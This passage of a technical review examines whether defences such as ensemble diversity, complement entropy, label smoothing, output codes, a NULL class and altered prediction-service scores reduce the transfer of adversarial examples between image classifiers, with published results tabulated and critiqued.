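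*Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) tests an attacker who has some of the training pictures and can get labels but not scores from the ensemble. The attacker has the ensemble label the pictures, trains a source model on them, uses that model to generate more pictures for the ensemble to label, and repeats. The attacker then runs ordinary gradient attacks on the finished source model.

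Mahmood and colleagues chose ADP for this test because a method that reduced transfer should resist such attacks. However, the ADP ensemble did slightly worse than a single undefended network on CIFAR-10 and about the same on Fashion-MNIST. They varied the attacker's share of the training data from 1% to 100% and found no significant benefit from ADP. They could not explain the result on CIFAR-10, where ADP's clean accuracy was slightly higher than the undefended network's.

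The lack of benefit is easier to explain than the slight decline. ADP's loss function separates the members from one another, but not from a model that an outsider trains. The labels that the attacker collects contain only the top class, on which the members agree, so ADP's changes to the wrong-class scores are absent from the attacker's training data.

### Adding adversarial training

ADP might still help as a supplement to adversarial training. Pang and colleagues reported that adding it to PGD-based adversarial training on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy under ten-step PGD at 0.02 from 32.8% to 36.2%.

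Bui and colleagues repeated the comparison with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. The table gives accuracy in per cent at a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for CIFAR-100. Every ensemble used adversarial training.

| Data set and network | Members | Without ADP | With ADP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 2 | 18.5 | 17.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 3 | 18.4 | 17.6 |
| CIFAR-10, simpler network | 2 | 25.0 | 24.4 |
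| CIFAR-10, simpler network | 3 | 25.5 | 28.1 |
| CIFAR-100, simpler network | 2 | 15.1 | 14.8 |
| CIFAR-100, simpler network | 3 | 15.8 | 23.0 |

These figures come from 1,000 pictures, so differences of a point or two could easily be chance. Only the last row shows a clear gain, which is the best evidence in ADP's favour. Surprisingly, it comes from CIFAR-100, where ADP had helped least in the original experiments. Some of the gain reflects a better classifier overall, since the ADP ensemble also classified more unaltered pictures correctly (52.6% against 40.8%). But it also kept a larger share of that accuracy under attack, about 44% compared with 39%.

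The gain may depend on the number of members, but a slightly uneven split of the wrong classes is unlikely to be the reason. The corollary requires an even split, which three members can make of 9 or 99 wrong classes and two can't. But two members can come close, splitting 9 into four and five, or 99 into 49 and 50.

### Why different scores need not mean different weaknesses

The theorems describe the members' outputs on unaltered training pictures, but transfer depends on their outputs on altered pictures, which the ADP loss never uses.

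Networks can rank the wrong classes differently and still be fooled by the same adversarial examples. Rearranging a network's wrong-class scores in a final step leaves its decision boundaries unchanged. Three copies of one network could therefore each give the top class a probability of 0.59 and divide the rest among a different set of three wrong classes. The ADP loss would be at its minimum for every picture that the network classifies correctly, yet every adversarial example that fooled one copy would fool them all. Real ADP members start from different weights and won't become copies, but the loss does not reward them for having different weaknesses.

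Members with different scores can still depend on the same evidence for the true class. Suppose all three recognise cats by one faint pattern in the fur. An attacker who erases it might lower the score for cat to 0.10 in every member, and each member might then give 0.60 to a different wrong class. If those classes are dog, truck and ship, each averages at least 0.20 across the ensemble, while cat averages 0.10. The ensemble then gives a wrong answer even though no two members make the same mistake.

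Diversity would be more useful here to a system that can reject suspicious pictures. Pang and colleagues used the diversity measure to detect altered pictures and found it effective on 1,000 clean and 1,000 altered CIFAR-10 pictures. However, they used standard attacks at large budgets, and an attacker who knew about the detector could try to evade it, as later attackers did with the trapdoor detector.

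An ensemble's members need to fail on different altered pictures. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that if members fail nearly independently on attacked pictures, the failure rate of a majority vote falls exponentially as the ensemble grows. For example, if each member independently fails 30% of the time, a vote of three fails 22% of the time and a vote of nine fails 10%. Varied scores on clean pictures don't establish that members fail independently on attacked ones, and the high transfer between ADP members suggests that their failures are strongly linked. A white-box attacker links failures further by searching for alterations that fool many members together.

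Bui and colleagues add that low transfer between members is not enough to make an ensemble robust. They compared adversarially trained two-member ensembles on CIFAR-10, and measured how much more accurate each member was on examples crafted against the other member than on examples crafted against itself. The two gaps added up to 59 points for ADP and 34 for their own method, so attacks transferred less easily between the ADP members. But the ADP ensemble was less robust, with 42.9% accuracy under attack compared with 45.5% for theirs. The ADP members were individually weaker, with 31% and 33% accuracy under direct attack, while both members of the other ensemble had more than 41%.

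### Later ensemble methods

Bui and colleagues' method also changes the members' scores, but on altered pictures. At each training step, they craft an adversarial example on one member and train that member to classify it correctly. If another member classifies the example correctly, training reinforces that answer. If it gives a wrong answer, training flattens its probabilities so that its mistake carries little weight in the average. In practice, they blend the two adjustments according to the probability that the member gives the true class.

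This addresses the earlier example in which one confident member outvoted two correct ones. With three adversarially trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, the method kept 20.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 17.6% for ADP. On CIFAR-100, it kept 25.9%, compared with 23.0%. These improvements are modest, and the method is not designed to give each member its own set of wrong classes.

Much of the later research has moved away from wrong-class scores. *Learning from Peers* (2025) lists ADP beside newer methods that separate the members' gradients, non-robust features or internal representations. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes a similar range of approaches, including adversarial training against publicly available models. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) still discusses ADP, but as background on ensemble defences.

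ADP's loss still appears in newer work. *Two is Better than One* (2025), which presents an ensemble defence for compact models, gives the loss in full, including the entropy and log-diversity terms.

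## Do flatter scores, output codes or redefined classes reduce transfer?

A defender can change a classifier's wrong-class scores without using a decoy or an ensemble. Training can push the wrong classes towards equal scores, give each class a long code instead of a single output, or use a different list of classes. All three methods have produced impressive accuracy under attack, but few of the tests measured transfer. The clearest reduction in transfer comes from output codes on handwritten digits, and it nearly disappears on photographs.

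### Evening out the wrong classes

In *Complement Objective Training*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) add a second objective to cross-entropy. If p_g is the probability of the true class, wrong class j has this share of what remains:

r_j = p_j / (1 − p_g)

The complement entropy of a picture is the entropy of those shares:

H = −Σ r_j log r_j

With K classes, H reaches its maximum, log(K − 1), when all the wrong classes are equally probable. Each training step updates the weights twice, first to lower the cross-entropy and then to raise H.

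H has a weakness of its own, which is that it can be at its maximum when the answer is wrong. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Guided Complement Entropy*, therefore weight it by the probability of the true class and train on the result alone:

G = p_g^α × H / log(K − 1)

The exponent α is 1/3 in their robustness tests. They call this quantity a loss, but training has to maximise it with the sign as printed.

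The table shows both measures for a photograph of a cat.

| Cat, dog, fox, truck | Cross-entropy | H | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.24, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.36 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.10 | 0.99 |
| 0.10, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 2.30 | 1.10 | 0.46 |

Swapping dog and truck in the first row would not change any of the numbers. Neither method sets an order for the wrong classes, so neither can steer an attacker towards a misleading class, as the luring loss is meant to do. A cross-entropy attack on a perfectly flat model raises the scores of all wrong classes equally, much as an attack with the relative cross-entropy loss does.

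Flattening might still make the model itself harder to fool, because cat's logit leads dog's by 1.1 in the first row but leads every other logit by 1.9 in the second. The wider lead helps only if the attacker's changes to the picture don't move the logits proportionally further.

### Do weak gradients explain the gains?

Chen, Wang and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples crafted on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks transfer to networks of the same design trained with the complement objective. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.1, or about 25 of its 255 levels. The table gives the percentage of pictures misclassified.

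| Network | Ordinary, direct, 1 step | Complement, direct, 1 step | Complement, transfer, 1 step | Ordinary, direct, 10 steps | Complement, transfer, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 62.2 | 52.7 | 55.0 | 88.0 | 84.4 |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | 65.6 | 56.2 | 59.4 | 84.6 | 83.8 |
| ResNeXt-29 | 70.2 | 61.6 | 65.8 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 59.4 | 55.5 | 57.3 | 82.0 | 80.9 |
| DenseNet-BC-121 | 66.0 | 56.0 | 62.4 | 87.0 | 83.7 |

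The new networks' error rate on transferred one-step examples is 2 to 7 points lower than that of the source network, on which the examples were crafted. With ten steps, it is 1 to 4 points lower. Flatter scores may not explain even this small gap. The experiment has no second ordinary network as a control, and one would probably also make fewer errors than the source, because the examples weren't crafted on it.

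The one-step results also suggest that the defended networks' gradients are a poor guide for attacks, as Yang and colleagues suspected of the eight-member ADP ensemble. In every row, examples crafted on the ordinary network do more damage than those crafted on the defended network itself. This is partly due to the attack, which followed the summed gradients of both training objectives. Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest that the complement gradient may oppose the ordinary one, in which case an attack would work better using only the ordinary gradient.

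Guided complement entropy has only white-box results. These are accuracies, in per cent, for a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10. The first four attacks had a perturbation budget of 0.04, or about 10/255 in pixel levels.

| Attack | Ordinary | Complement objective | Guided complement entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 14.8 | 33.6 | 41.2 |
| Iterative FGSM, 10 steps | 0.3 | 7.5 | 19.6 |
| Momentum, 40 steps | 0 | 0 | 15.4 |
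| PGD, 40 steps | 0 | not reported | 5.9 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

The advantage shrinks from 26 points to under 1 as the attack changes. Under the momentum attack, accuracy falls only from 15.4% to 12.7% when the budget grows fivefold. An attack that worked properly would reduce accuracy much more with that increase.

On handwritten digits, the accuracy of a network trained with guided complement entropy seemed to depend on where the attack started. With perturbations of up to 0.2, the network kept 39.8% accuracy under the momentum attack but 9.6% under PGD, while an ordinary network kept about 2% under both. Both attacks took 40 steps, but the momentum attack started at the original image and PGD started at a random point near it. The gradient at the original image is probably a poor guide for attacking the defended network, although the momentum term may account for some of the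 difference.

Chen, Liang and colleagues also add their objective to adversarial training and report an improvement. On CIFAR-10, the result rose from 41.50% to 41.57% at the same budget, which is too small to matter.

### Label smoothing as a target and as a source

Label smoothing is an older and more common way to flatten scores. It moves a fraction α of the training label from the true class to all K classes equally, so the true class has a target probability of 1 − α + α/K and every other class has α/K. If the network matches these targets exactly, the true class leads every other logit by

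m = log((1 − α + α/K) / (α/K))

With ten classes, the lead is 4.5 points at α = 0.1 and only 0.75 at α = 0.9.

In *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.9 and attacked it at a budget of 8/255. The table compares its accuracy (%) with that of a standard adversarially trained network.

| Attack | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
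|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 67.2 | 56.9 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.8 | 51.2 |
| MultiTargeted | 25.0 | 50.3 |
| Auto-PGD | 6.9 | 49.4 |
| Output Diversified Initialization | 0.15 | 49.1 |

MultiTargeted aims at a different wrong class each time it restarts, and Auto-PGD adjusts its own step size. Output Diversified Initialization chooses starting points where the network's logits differ widely. The smoothed network looks much more robust than the adversarially trained one under twenty steps of PGD, but Output Diversified Initialization makes it misclassify almost every image. Fu and colleagues found that varying the starting point helped the attacker most and changing the loss helped least, which fits the pattern for guided complement entropy.

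They also found that label smoothing does not protect against examples transferred from an ordinary network. A transfer attacker never uses the smoothed model's gradients, so it doesn't matter whether they are misleading.

Smoothing might instead help by making a released model a poor source for attacks on other models. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained source models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, using label smoothing and three methods that alter the training images. All four methods made the source's gradients less similar to the target's, generally more so when applied more strongly, and made the source's adversarial examples transfer less well.

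Label smoothing made the source smoother on both data sets. Demontis and colleagues found that this usually improves transfer, but here the loss of gradient similarity seems to have outweighed that advantage.

The same trade-off may explain what Zhang, Hu and colleagues call "little robustness". Adversarial training makes a network a better source of transferable attacks when the budget is small, but a worse one when it is large. They attribute this to smoothness, which keeps improving as the budget grows, and gradient similarity, which keeps falling. They hypothesise that similarity falls because adversarial examples shift the training data away from natural images.

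*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by white-box robustness and drew one source model from each tenth of the list. Robustness had no clear correlation with how well the sources' adversarial examples transferred, with coefficients between −0.5 and 0.5 depending on the attack. Ten models are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and a simple correlation could also miss a relationship in which transfer rises and then falls as robustness increases. Still, a company can't assume that a model that resists attack is safe to release.

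As with the luring decoy, an attacker can ignore a released smoothed model and train an ordinary one. Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe how to train better source models by combining a penalty on large input gradients with a training method that seeks flat regions of the loss. The method also worked against three commercial image-recognition services.

### Giving each class a code

An ordinary classifier has one output per class and is trained on "one-hot" labels, with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. An output code replaces each label with a different list of numbers, which may be longer. The network learns to produce the list for the right class, and it predicts the class whose list is nearest to its output.

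Suppose each of four classes has a code of four numbers, and the network's output for a photograph is (0.9, 0.6, 0.8, 0.1).

| Class | Code | Squared distance from output |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.02 |
| Dog | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 3.82 |
| Truck | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 4.62 |
| Fox | 1, −1, −1, 1 | 6.62 |

The answer is cat and the runner-up is dog. The distances produce an output ranking just as logits do, with the smallest first.

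Kim, Bargal and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-way Encoding for Robustness*, give each class a code of 2,000 numbers. They make the codes from random vectors, which they adjust to be perpendicular to one another and scale to the same length. Training minimises the squared distance between the output and the code for the true class.

Their argument that this should reduce transfer starts at the last layer. With one-hot labels and cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to logit i is p_i − t_i, where t_i is 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise. Whatever the network's design, this gradient is negative for the true class and positive for every other class. Kim and colleagues believe that this shared pattern carries back through the layers and makes the networks' input gradients similar.

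With a code and squared error, the sign of the gradient at each output depends on whether that output is above or below its target. The output in the example is too low in all four positions for cat. Another network might give (1.1, 0.9, 1.2, 0.8), which is too high in the first and third positions and too low in the others. Both networks predict cat, but their last-layer gradients have opposite signs in the first and third positions.

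There is a complication, which follows from expanding the squared distance. For an output s and a code c_i, it equals

|s|² + |c_i|² − 2 s · c_i

The first two terms are the same for every class, the second because all the codes have the same length. The nearest code is therefore the one with the largest dot product s · c_i. These dot products are ordinary logits, and the code acts as a fixed linear layer at the end of the network. A code can therefore make a target harder to fool only by changing what the rest of the network learns. It can also mislead an attacker who uses the coded network as a source, because moving the output perpendicular to all ten codes increases its distance from the right code without raising any wrong class's logit relative to the right one's. A code of 2,000 numbers leaves 1,990 independent directions of this kind.

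### How well do codes prevent transfer?

Kim and colleagues tested two small network designs, A and C, on MNIST digits. They crafted FGSM examples with a budget of 0.2 on an ordinary network of one design and gave them to several versions of the other design. The table shows the percentage of these examples that each target classified correctly.

| Target's labels and loss | Design A | Design C |
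|---|---|---|
| One-hot, cross-entropy | 56.8 | 30.1 |
| One-hot, squared error | 55.9 | 42.1 |
| Code, cross-entropy | 67.4 | 53.7 |
| Code of 2,000 numbers, squared error | 92.5 | 94.3 |

This is a large reduction in transfer, and it improves accuracy rather than just making the two models disagree. An attacker who knows the code can do somewhat better. When both networks used the same code, the targets classified 82.9% and 87.5% correctly. The correlation between the signs of the input gradients was 0.25 for two ordinary networks, 0.09 for two coded ones, and 0.03 or less for one of each.

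Neither the code nor the squared error achieves much alone, but the third row also has only ten outputs, so the number of outputs could explain the difference. In a separate test, accuracy on transferred examples rose from 45% with codes of ten numbers to 71% with 80 and 84% with 2,000. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the number of possible sign patterns in the gradient, which doubles with every added output. Their explanation accounts better for why examples made on a coded network transfer poorly than for why a coded network resists examples made on other networks, since the target's answer depends only on ten dot products.

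On CIFAR-10, they combined the code with adversarial training and compared it with an ordinary adversarially trained network. The budget was 8/255.

| Attack | One-hot: accuracy (%) | Code: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer from one-hot source | 62.5 | 65.2 |
| Transfer from coded source | 73.8 | 72.2 |
| White-box PGD, 5,000 steps, 50 restarts | 44.9 | 52.4 |

The code gains less than 3 points against an ordinary source, and the network with the code does slightly worse against a coded source. Adversarial training probably leaves little transfer for the code to prevent. The attacker doesn't need to know the code, since an ordinary source works better against both targets.

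The coded source's result also depends on when the attack stops. The coded target kept 83.0% accuracy when the attack stopped soon after fooling its source, but 72.2% when it continued until the source misclassified the input with much higher confidence. The one-step MNIST attacks may have understated transfer in the same way.

The white-box gain is larger, at 7.5 points, but the attack may be getting stuck at intermediate budgets. The coded network's accuracy falls only from 55.8% to 48.1% as the budget rises from 6 to 14 levels, then drops to 29.7% at 18 levels. Kim and colleagues did test attacks that use no gradients, and these did not break the network.

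In another experiment, they retrained a stolen CIFAR-10 model that contained a watermark, a set of marked pictures that its owner had taught it to misclassify. After retraining with one-hot labels, the model still gave the owner's chosen wrong answer on 87.8% of those pictures. After retraining with codes, it did so on 12.9%, even though the convolutional layers stayed frozen. If the marked pictures behave like transferable adversarial examples, as Kim and colleagues argue, then changing only the last part of a network can disrupt transfer considerably. Retraining with codes also gives thieves a way to hide where a model came from.

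### Error-correcting codes and the attack that defeated them

Verma and Swami (2019) give each class a code of zeros and ones and use a separate binary classifier for each position in the code. Here is a small version for four classes.

| Class | Classifier 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fox | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Truck | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

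Any two codes differ in at least three positions, so the system can correct one wrong output. If an attack on the cat photograph flips only the first output, the result is 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, and the nearest code is still the one for cat. If it flips the first two outputs, the nearest code is the one for truck.

The classifiers also learn different tasks. The first separates cats from dogs, while the third groups them together. The hope is that a perturbation that fools one classifier won't fool the others, and so will rarely flip enough outputs.

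The first results were promising. *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes* (2020) recounts that output codes reduced the success rate of the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 from 100% with one-hot labels to 29%. But these attacks were untargeted, and the paper argues that targeted attacks also need testing because they suit a wider range of attackers' aims.

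In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues noticed that the defence appeared to keep nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5. A budget that large can turn any picture a uniform grey, so the attack must have been failing. They traced the failure to the code that calculated the attack's loss, which squeezed each output into the range from 0 to 1, took a logarithm, applied softmax, and took another logarithm. These steps are numerically unstable and ruin the gradients.

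Removing the squeezing step and the first logarithm, and switching to a loss based on the gap between class scores, reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy from the reported 57% to under 20% at a perturbation budget of 0.031. Targeting each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with five random starts for each, and counting a success at any step reduced it to below 5%.

An attacker who has every classifier's gradients can thus find a single perturbation that flips enough outputs. This result doesn't measure how well examples from an outside attacker's own model would transfer. Mahmood and colleagues point out that Verma and Swami did not consider black-box attackers, and that the successful attack was white-box.

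The same set of attacks broke a method related to multi-way encoding. This method trains a network to place each class near a fixed vector, and directly attacking the distances to those vectors reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to under 0.5%. This does not refute the results of Kim and colleagues, whose white-box attack already used distances, but it shows how misleading a softmax-based attack on such a network can be.

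*Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) trains all the binary classifiers together and reports accuracy up to 17.4 points higher than Verma and Swami's version on CIFAR-10 under well-known white-box attacks. The robustness of Verma and Swami's version later collapsed, so outperforming it under such attacks is weak evidence of robustness. The idea remains in use, and *Contrastive ECOC* (2025) proposes learning the codes instead of fixing them in advance.

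### Different classes for the same pictures

A model can also have a different list of classes from the one the attacker expects. Zhao and Stamm (2021), in *The Effect of Class Definitions on the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, tested this on forensic networks, which look for signs that someone has edited a picture. They trained six network designs on the same data with three lists of classes:

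- "unaltered" and "manipulated"
- "unaltered", added noise, blurring and median filtering (a kind of smoothing)
- "unaltered" and fifteen classes that specify both the edit and its strength

They then took 6,000 edited image patches and tried to make the networks classify them as "unaltered". One attack, a targeted form of iterative FGSM, succeeded on 63% to 100% of patches against the source network, but on none against networks of the same design with a different list of classes. This held for every design and every combination of lists.

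The other attack trained a second network to modify edited pictures so that they passed as unedited. Its success rates are percentages averaged over the six designs.

| Source's classes | Target with 2 classes | Target with 4 classes | Target with 16 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79 | 12.2 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 11.1 | 93 | 5.9 |
| 16 | 25.9 | 21.4 | 91 |

Transfer was usually low but varied widely, reaching 53.5% for one design. Sources with 16 classes gave the best results, perhaps because fooling them requires imitating an unaltered picture more closely.

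Both attacks were targeted, so the zeros don't necessarily mean that the networks answered correctly. If a four-class network mistakes blurring for added noise when the attack was aiming for a different class, the attack counts as failed even though the answer is wrong. A failed attack always means a correct answer only in the two-class networks.

The experiment also doesn't compare two separately trained networks with the same list of classes, which might show little transfer too. Zhao and Stamm cite an earlier finding by Barni and colleagues that attacks on forensic networks transfer poorly between designs and between training sets. Some of the effect may therefore come from retraining alone.

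The result may well not hold for ordinary image classifiers. Forensic networks rely on faint statistical traces, and an adversarial perturbation leaves traces of its own. A network that detects them can correctly classify the image as "manipulated", but perturbing a picture of a cat gives another network no similar evidence for "cat". Liu and colleagues' ImageNet tests also showed that ordinary classifiers of different designs share many weaknesses.

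A fair test on ordinary pictures would train one network on broad classes such as "animal" and another on individual species, with a second copy of each as a control. Until someone runs that test, the forensic results are mainly a reason to try it.

### A class for suspicious pictures

In *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017) add one class to the usual list, called NULL, for pictures that someone seems to have tampered with. The training has three stages:

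1. Train the network briefly on clean pictures.
2. Attack a validation set by changing one pixel at a time, and record how many changes each picture needs before the network gets it wrong. If 60% of the pictures need no more than a certain number, then an altered picture with that many changes gets a NULL probability of 0.6.
3. Train on a mixture of clean and altered pictures, giving each altered picture the NULL probability for its number of changes.

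The original classes keep their relative proportions. Suppose there are ten classes, and the label for a clean picture gives 0.9 to the true class and splits 0.1 among the other nine. At a NULL probability of 0.6, the true class gets 0.36 and the nine wrong classes share 0.04.

With NULL training, as an attacker alters a picture of a cat, the class that overtakes cat in the ranking should be NULL instead of dog or truck. The system can then reject the picture or ask a person to look at it. Unlike the flattening methods, NULL training also sets the ranking on altered pictures, where transfer happens.

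Hosseini and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the target gave a wrong answer other than NULL. On MNIST, no examples transferred. On a dataset of 43 kinds of German traffic signs, transfer was close to zero when the attacker could change only a limited number of pixels, and under 10% when every pixel could change slightly. The remaining successes came from moderate perturbations, because the network usually classified the sign correctly when the change was small and returned NULL when it was large.

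The attackers in these tests were quite weak, with only 150 labelled digits or 250 labelled signs to train and validate their source models. Even so, 66% of their targeted examples transferred to an undefended MNIST network when they could change 10% of the pixels. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that more data would help the attacker.

Some attackers could also query the target for labels and add a NULL class to their own source model. Adding the class worked only slightly better than discarding the pictures the target rejected, because most queries returned NULL and revealed little about the boundaries between the other classes.

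A more capable attacker could ignore those replies and train a source model on thousands of public pictures using the published method. The attacker could then search over many steps for examples that fool the source model while keeping the NULL probability low. Carlini used the same kind of two-part search to defeat trapdoors, although he had the protected model's own gradients. To stop this attack, the NULL class would have to reject examples built specifically to avoid it, but the 2017 tests used only one-step and greedy attacks.

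## Can a prediction service reduce transfer by altering only the scores it returns?

Many companies keep a classifier on their own servers. Customers send it pictures and receive a probability for each class, but never see the network's weights. An attacker can still train a copy on the service's answers to use as a source model, as Mahmood and colleagues did against the ADP ensemble. Researchers call this model extraction or model stealing. The attacker then crafts adversarial examples on the copy and sends them to the service. The 2026 survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* points out that the attacker can study the copy offline, where the service's access controls and query limits don't apply.

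The service can try to degrade the copy by altering the scores it returns while keeping the top class the same. This does not change the service's own decision boundaries, so it can reduce transfer only by making the copy a worse source model.

### Accurate copies and dangerous copies

Research on altered scores mostly aims to protect a company's investment, so it measures how accurate an attacker's copy of the model is. For example, *Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) defines the attacker's goal as high accuracy on the service's test images.

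A copy's accuracy is an unreliable guide to how well attacks transfer from it to the service. Transfer depends more on how closely the copy's gradients resemble the service's. A defence might therefore make the copy a much worse rival product but leave it almost as useful for attacks.

*Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* (Lee, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) compared ways of choosing queries for copying a prediction service's model. One method, which other researchers had designed for crafting adversarial examples, repeatedly alters a few starting pictures to find where the service's answers change. Lee and colleagues found that the altered pictures fooled the service, so the copy learned the wrong classes from its answers. This is a problem for an attacker who wants an accurate copy, but an attacker who wants to fool the service may benefit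 from a copy that makes the same mistakes.

### Reversing the order of unlikely classes

Lee and colleagues' own defence, the reverse sigmoid, makes the probabilities misleading. If y_j is the probability of class j, the service returns

ŷ_j = a · [y_j − β · (s(γ · log(y_j / (1 − y_j))) − 1/2)]

where s(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)) is the sigmoid function, β sets the size of the change, γ sets its shape, and a rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The table applies the formula to a photograph of a cat, with β = 1 and γ = 0.2.

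| Class | True probability | Before rescaling | Returned probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.950 | 0.807 | 0.528 |
| Dog | 0.040 | 0.194 | 0.127 |
| Fox | 0.009 | 0.228 | 0.149 |
| Truck | 0.001 | 0.300 | 0.196 |

Cat stays first, but the formula reverses the order of the wrong classes because it adds most to the probabilities closest to zero. The change is also hard to undo, because true probabilities of 0.001 and about 0.24 both become 0.30 before rescaling, so the attacker can't tell which one the service started with.

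A copy that learned this ranking might misdirect attacks as the luring decoy does, but Lee and colleagues did not measure transfer. They measured how often the copy and the original service chose the same class for a test picture. After 19,200 queries, the reverse sigmoid lowered this agreement from 82% to 40% on CIFAR-10 and from 93% to 68% on MNIST.

The formula doesn't always preserve the top class. With the settings in the example, a class with a probability of one in a million scores 0.441 before rescaling, while a top class with a probability of 0.40 scores only 0.420. The top class can change only when the model is unsure. On CIFAR-10, the protected service gave the same top class as the original on only 85% of images.

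### Wrong answers for unfamiliar pictures

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, try to alter the answers to attackers only. They assume that an attacker lacks pictures like those the service learned from and has to send others, such as photographs of cats to a classifier of dog breeds. A classifier is usually less confident about unfamiliar pictures, so the defence uses the top probability to detect them. The service returns

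(1 − α) · f(x) + α · g(x), with α = 1 / (1 + exp(ν · (m − τ)))

where f gives the honest scores, m is the highest of them, and g is a second network, trained to give the correct class as low a probability as possible. The threshold is τ, and a large ν makes the change abrupt. With τ = 0.7 and ν = 1,000, a top probability of 0.71 produces almost entirely honest scores, and one of 0.69 produces almost entirely false ones.

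Kariyappa and Qureshi report that this lowers the copy's accuracy by up to 40%, while accuracy for honest users falls by less than 0.5%. But the defence changes the top class as well as the scores, which may help an attacker who only wants a wrong answer. Suppose the service gives a photograph of a cat a probability of 0.95 for "cat", and an attacker's alteration lowers it to 0.60. The original network still ranks "cat" first, but the service now returns the second network's answer, which is probably wrong. The attacker only has to lower the original network's confidence, which may take a smaller perturbation than changing its top class.

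### Scores that misdirect training

Orekondy and colleagues instead choose the altered scores by calculating their effect on the copy's training. Let G be a table with one row per class, which records how a small change in each of the copy's weights affects the logarithm of that class's probability. Training on honest scores y moves the weights in the direction Gᵀy, and training on altered scores ỹ moves them in the direction Gᵀỹ. For each query, the service looks for the ỹ that maximises

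‖ Gᵀỹ / ‖Gᵀỹ‖ − Gᵀy / ‖Gᵀy‖ ‖²

under these conditions:

- The altered scores are not negative and add up to 1.
- The absolute differences between ỹ and y add up to at most ε.
- In one version of the defence, the top class stays the same.

The service maximises 2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the unaltered and altered training steps. Because the service has no access to the copy, it calculates G on a stand-in network with random weights.

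Altering the scores misdirects the copy's training only to a fairly limited extent. In a test where the service did know the copy's weights, ε = 1 turned the average training step 24.9 degrees from the one unaltered scores would produce. This budget lets the service move half of the total probability between classes, but the cosine of the angle is 0.91, so the copy still learns mostly what it would from unaltered scores. The average step pointed away from the unaltered one only at ε = 2, which allows any change to the scores.

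This angle also concerns the copy's weights, whereas transfer depends on gradients with respect to pixels. The problem includes no incentive for the service to make the copy's pixel gradients point in a different direction from those of its own model.

The defence reduced the copies' accuracy, as Orekondy and colleagues intended. After 50,000 queries, it lowered the accuracy of a copied MNIST classifier from 99.1% to 69.8%, while reducing the service's own accuracy by less than 1%. For a classifier of 200 bird species, the copy's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 41.9% and the service's fell by 2%.

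Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, posed a problem that is easier to solve exactly. The service chooses a direction z in which to push the copy's weights and maximises the dot product of Gᵀỹ and z, with the same limits on the scores. Each class's value is the dot product of its row of G with z. The service does best by moving ε/2 of the probability from the classes with the lowest values to the class with the highest.

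In this example, ε = 0.4, so the service can move 0.2.

| Class | Value | True probability | Returned probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Dog | −2 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Fox | 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Truck | 3 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

The sum of each value times its probability rises from −0.46 to 0.54. Cat stays first, and truck moves from last to second. But the method doesn't guarantee that the top class stays the same. If cat had the lowest value and ε were 1, cat would fall to 0.20 and truck would rise to 0.51.

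Mazeika and colleagues use the same z for every query, so that the pushes add up instead of cancelling, and train the stand-in network on the attacker's queries. They compared their defence, gradient redirection, with the earlier ones against an attacker who queried a CIFAR-10 classifier with related photographs from ImageNet. Without a defence, the attacker's copy misclassified 9.0% of test pictures. The table gives the copy's error rate, in per cent, under two limits on how far the defence may distort the scores honest users receive.

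| Defence | Service loses 1 point of accuracy | Scores change by 0.5 in total |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 9.8 | 9.3 |
| Reverse sigmoid | not reported | 9.3 |
| Adaptive misinformation | 10.4 | 12.1 |
| Prediction poisoning | 12.6 | 9.5 |
| Gradient redirection | 16.4 | 15.5 |

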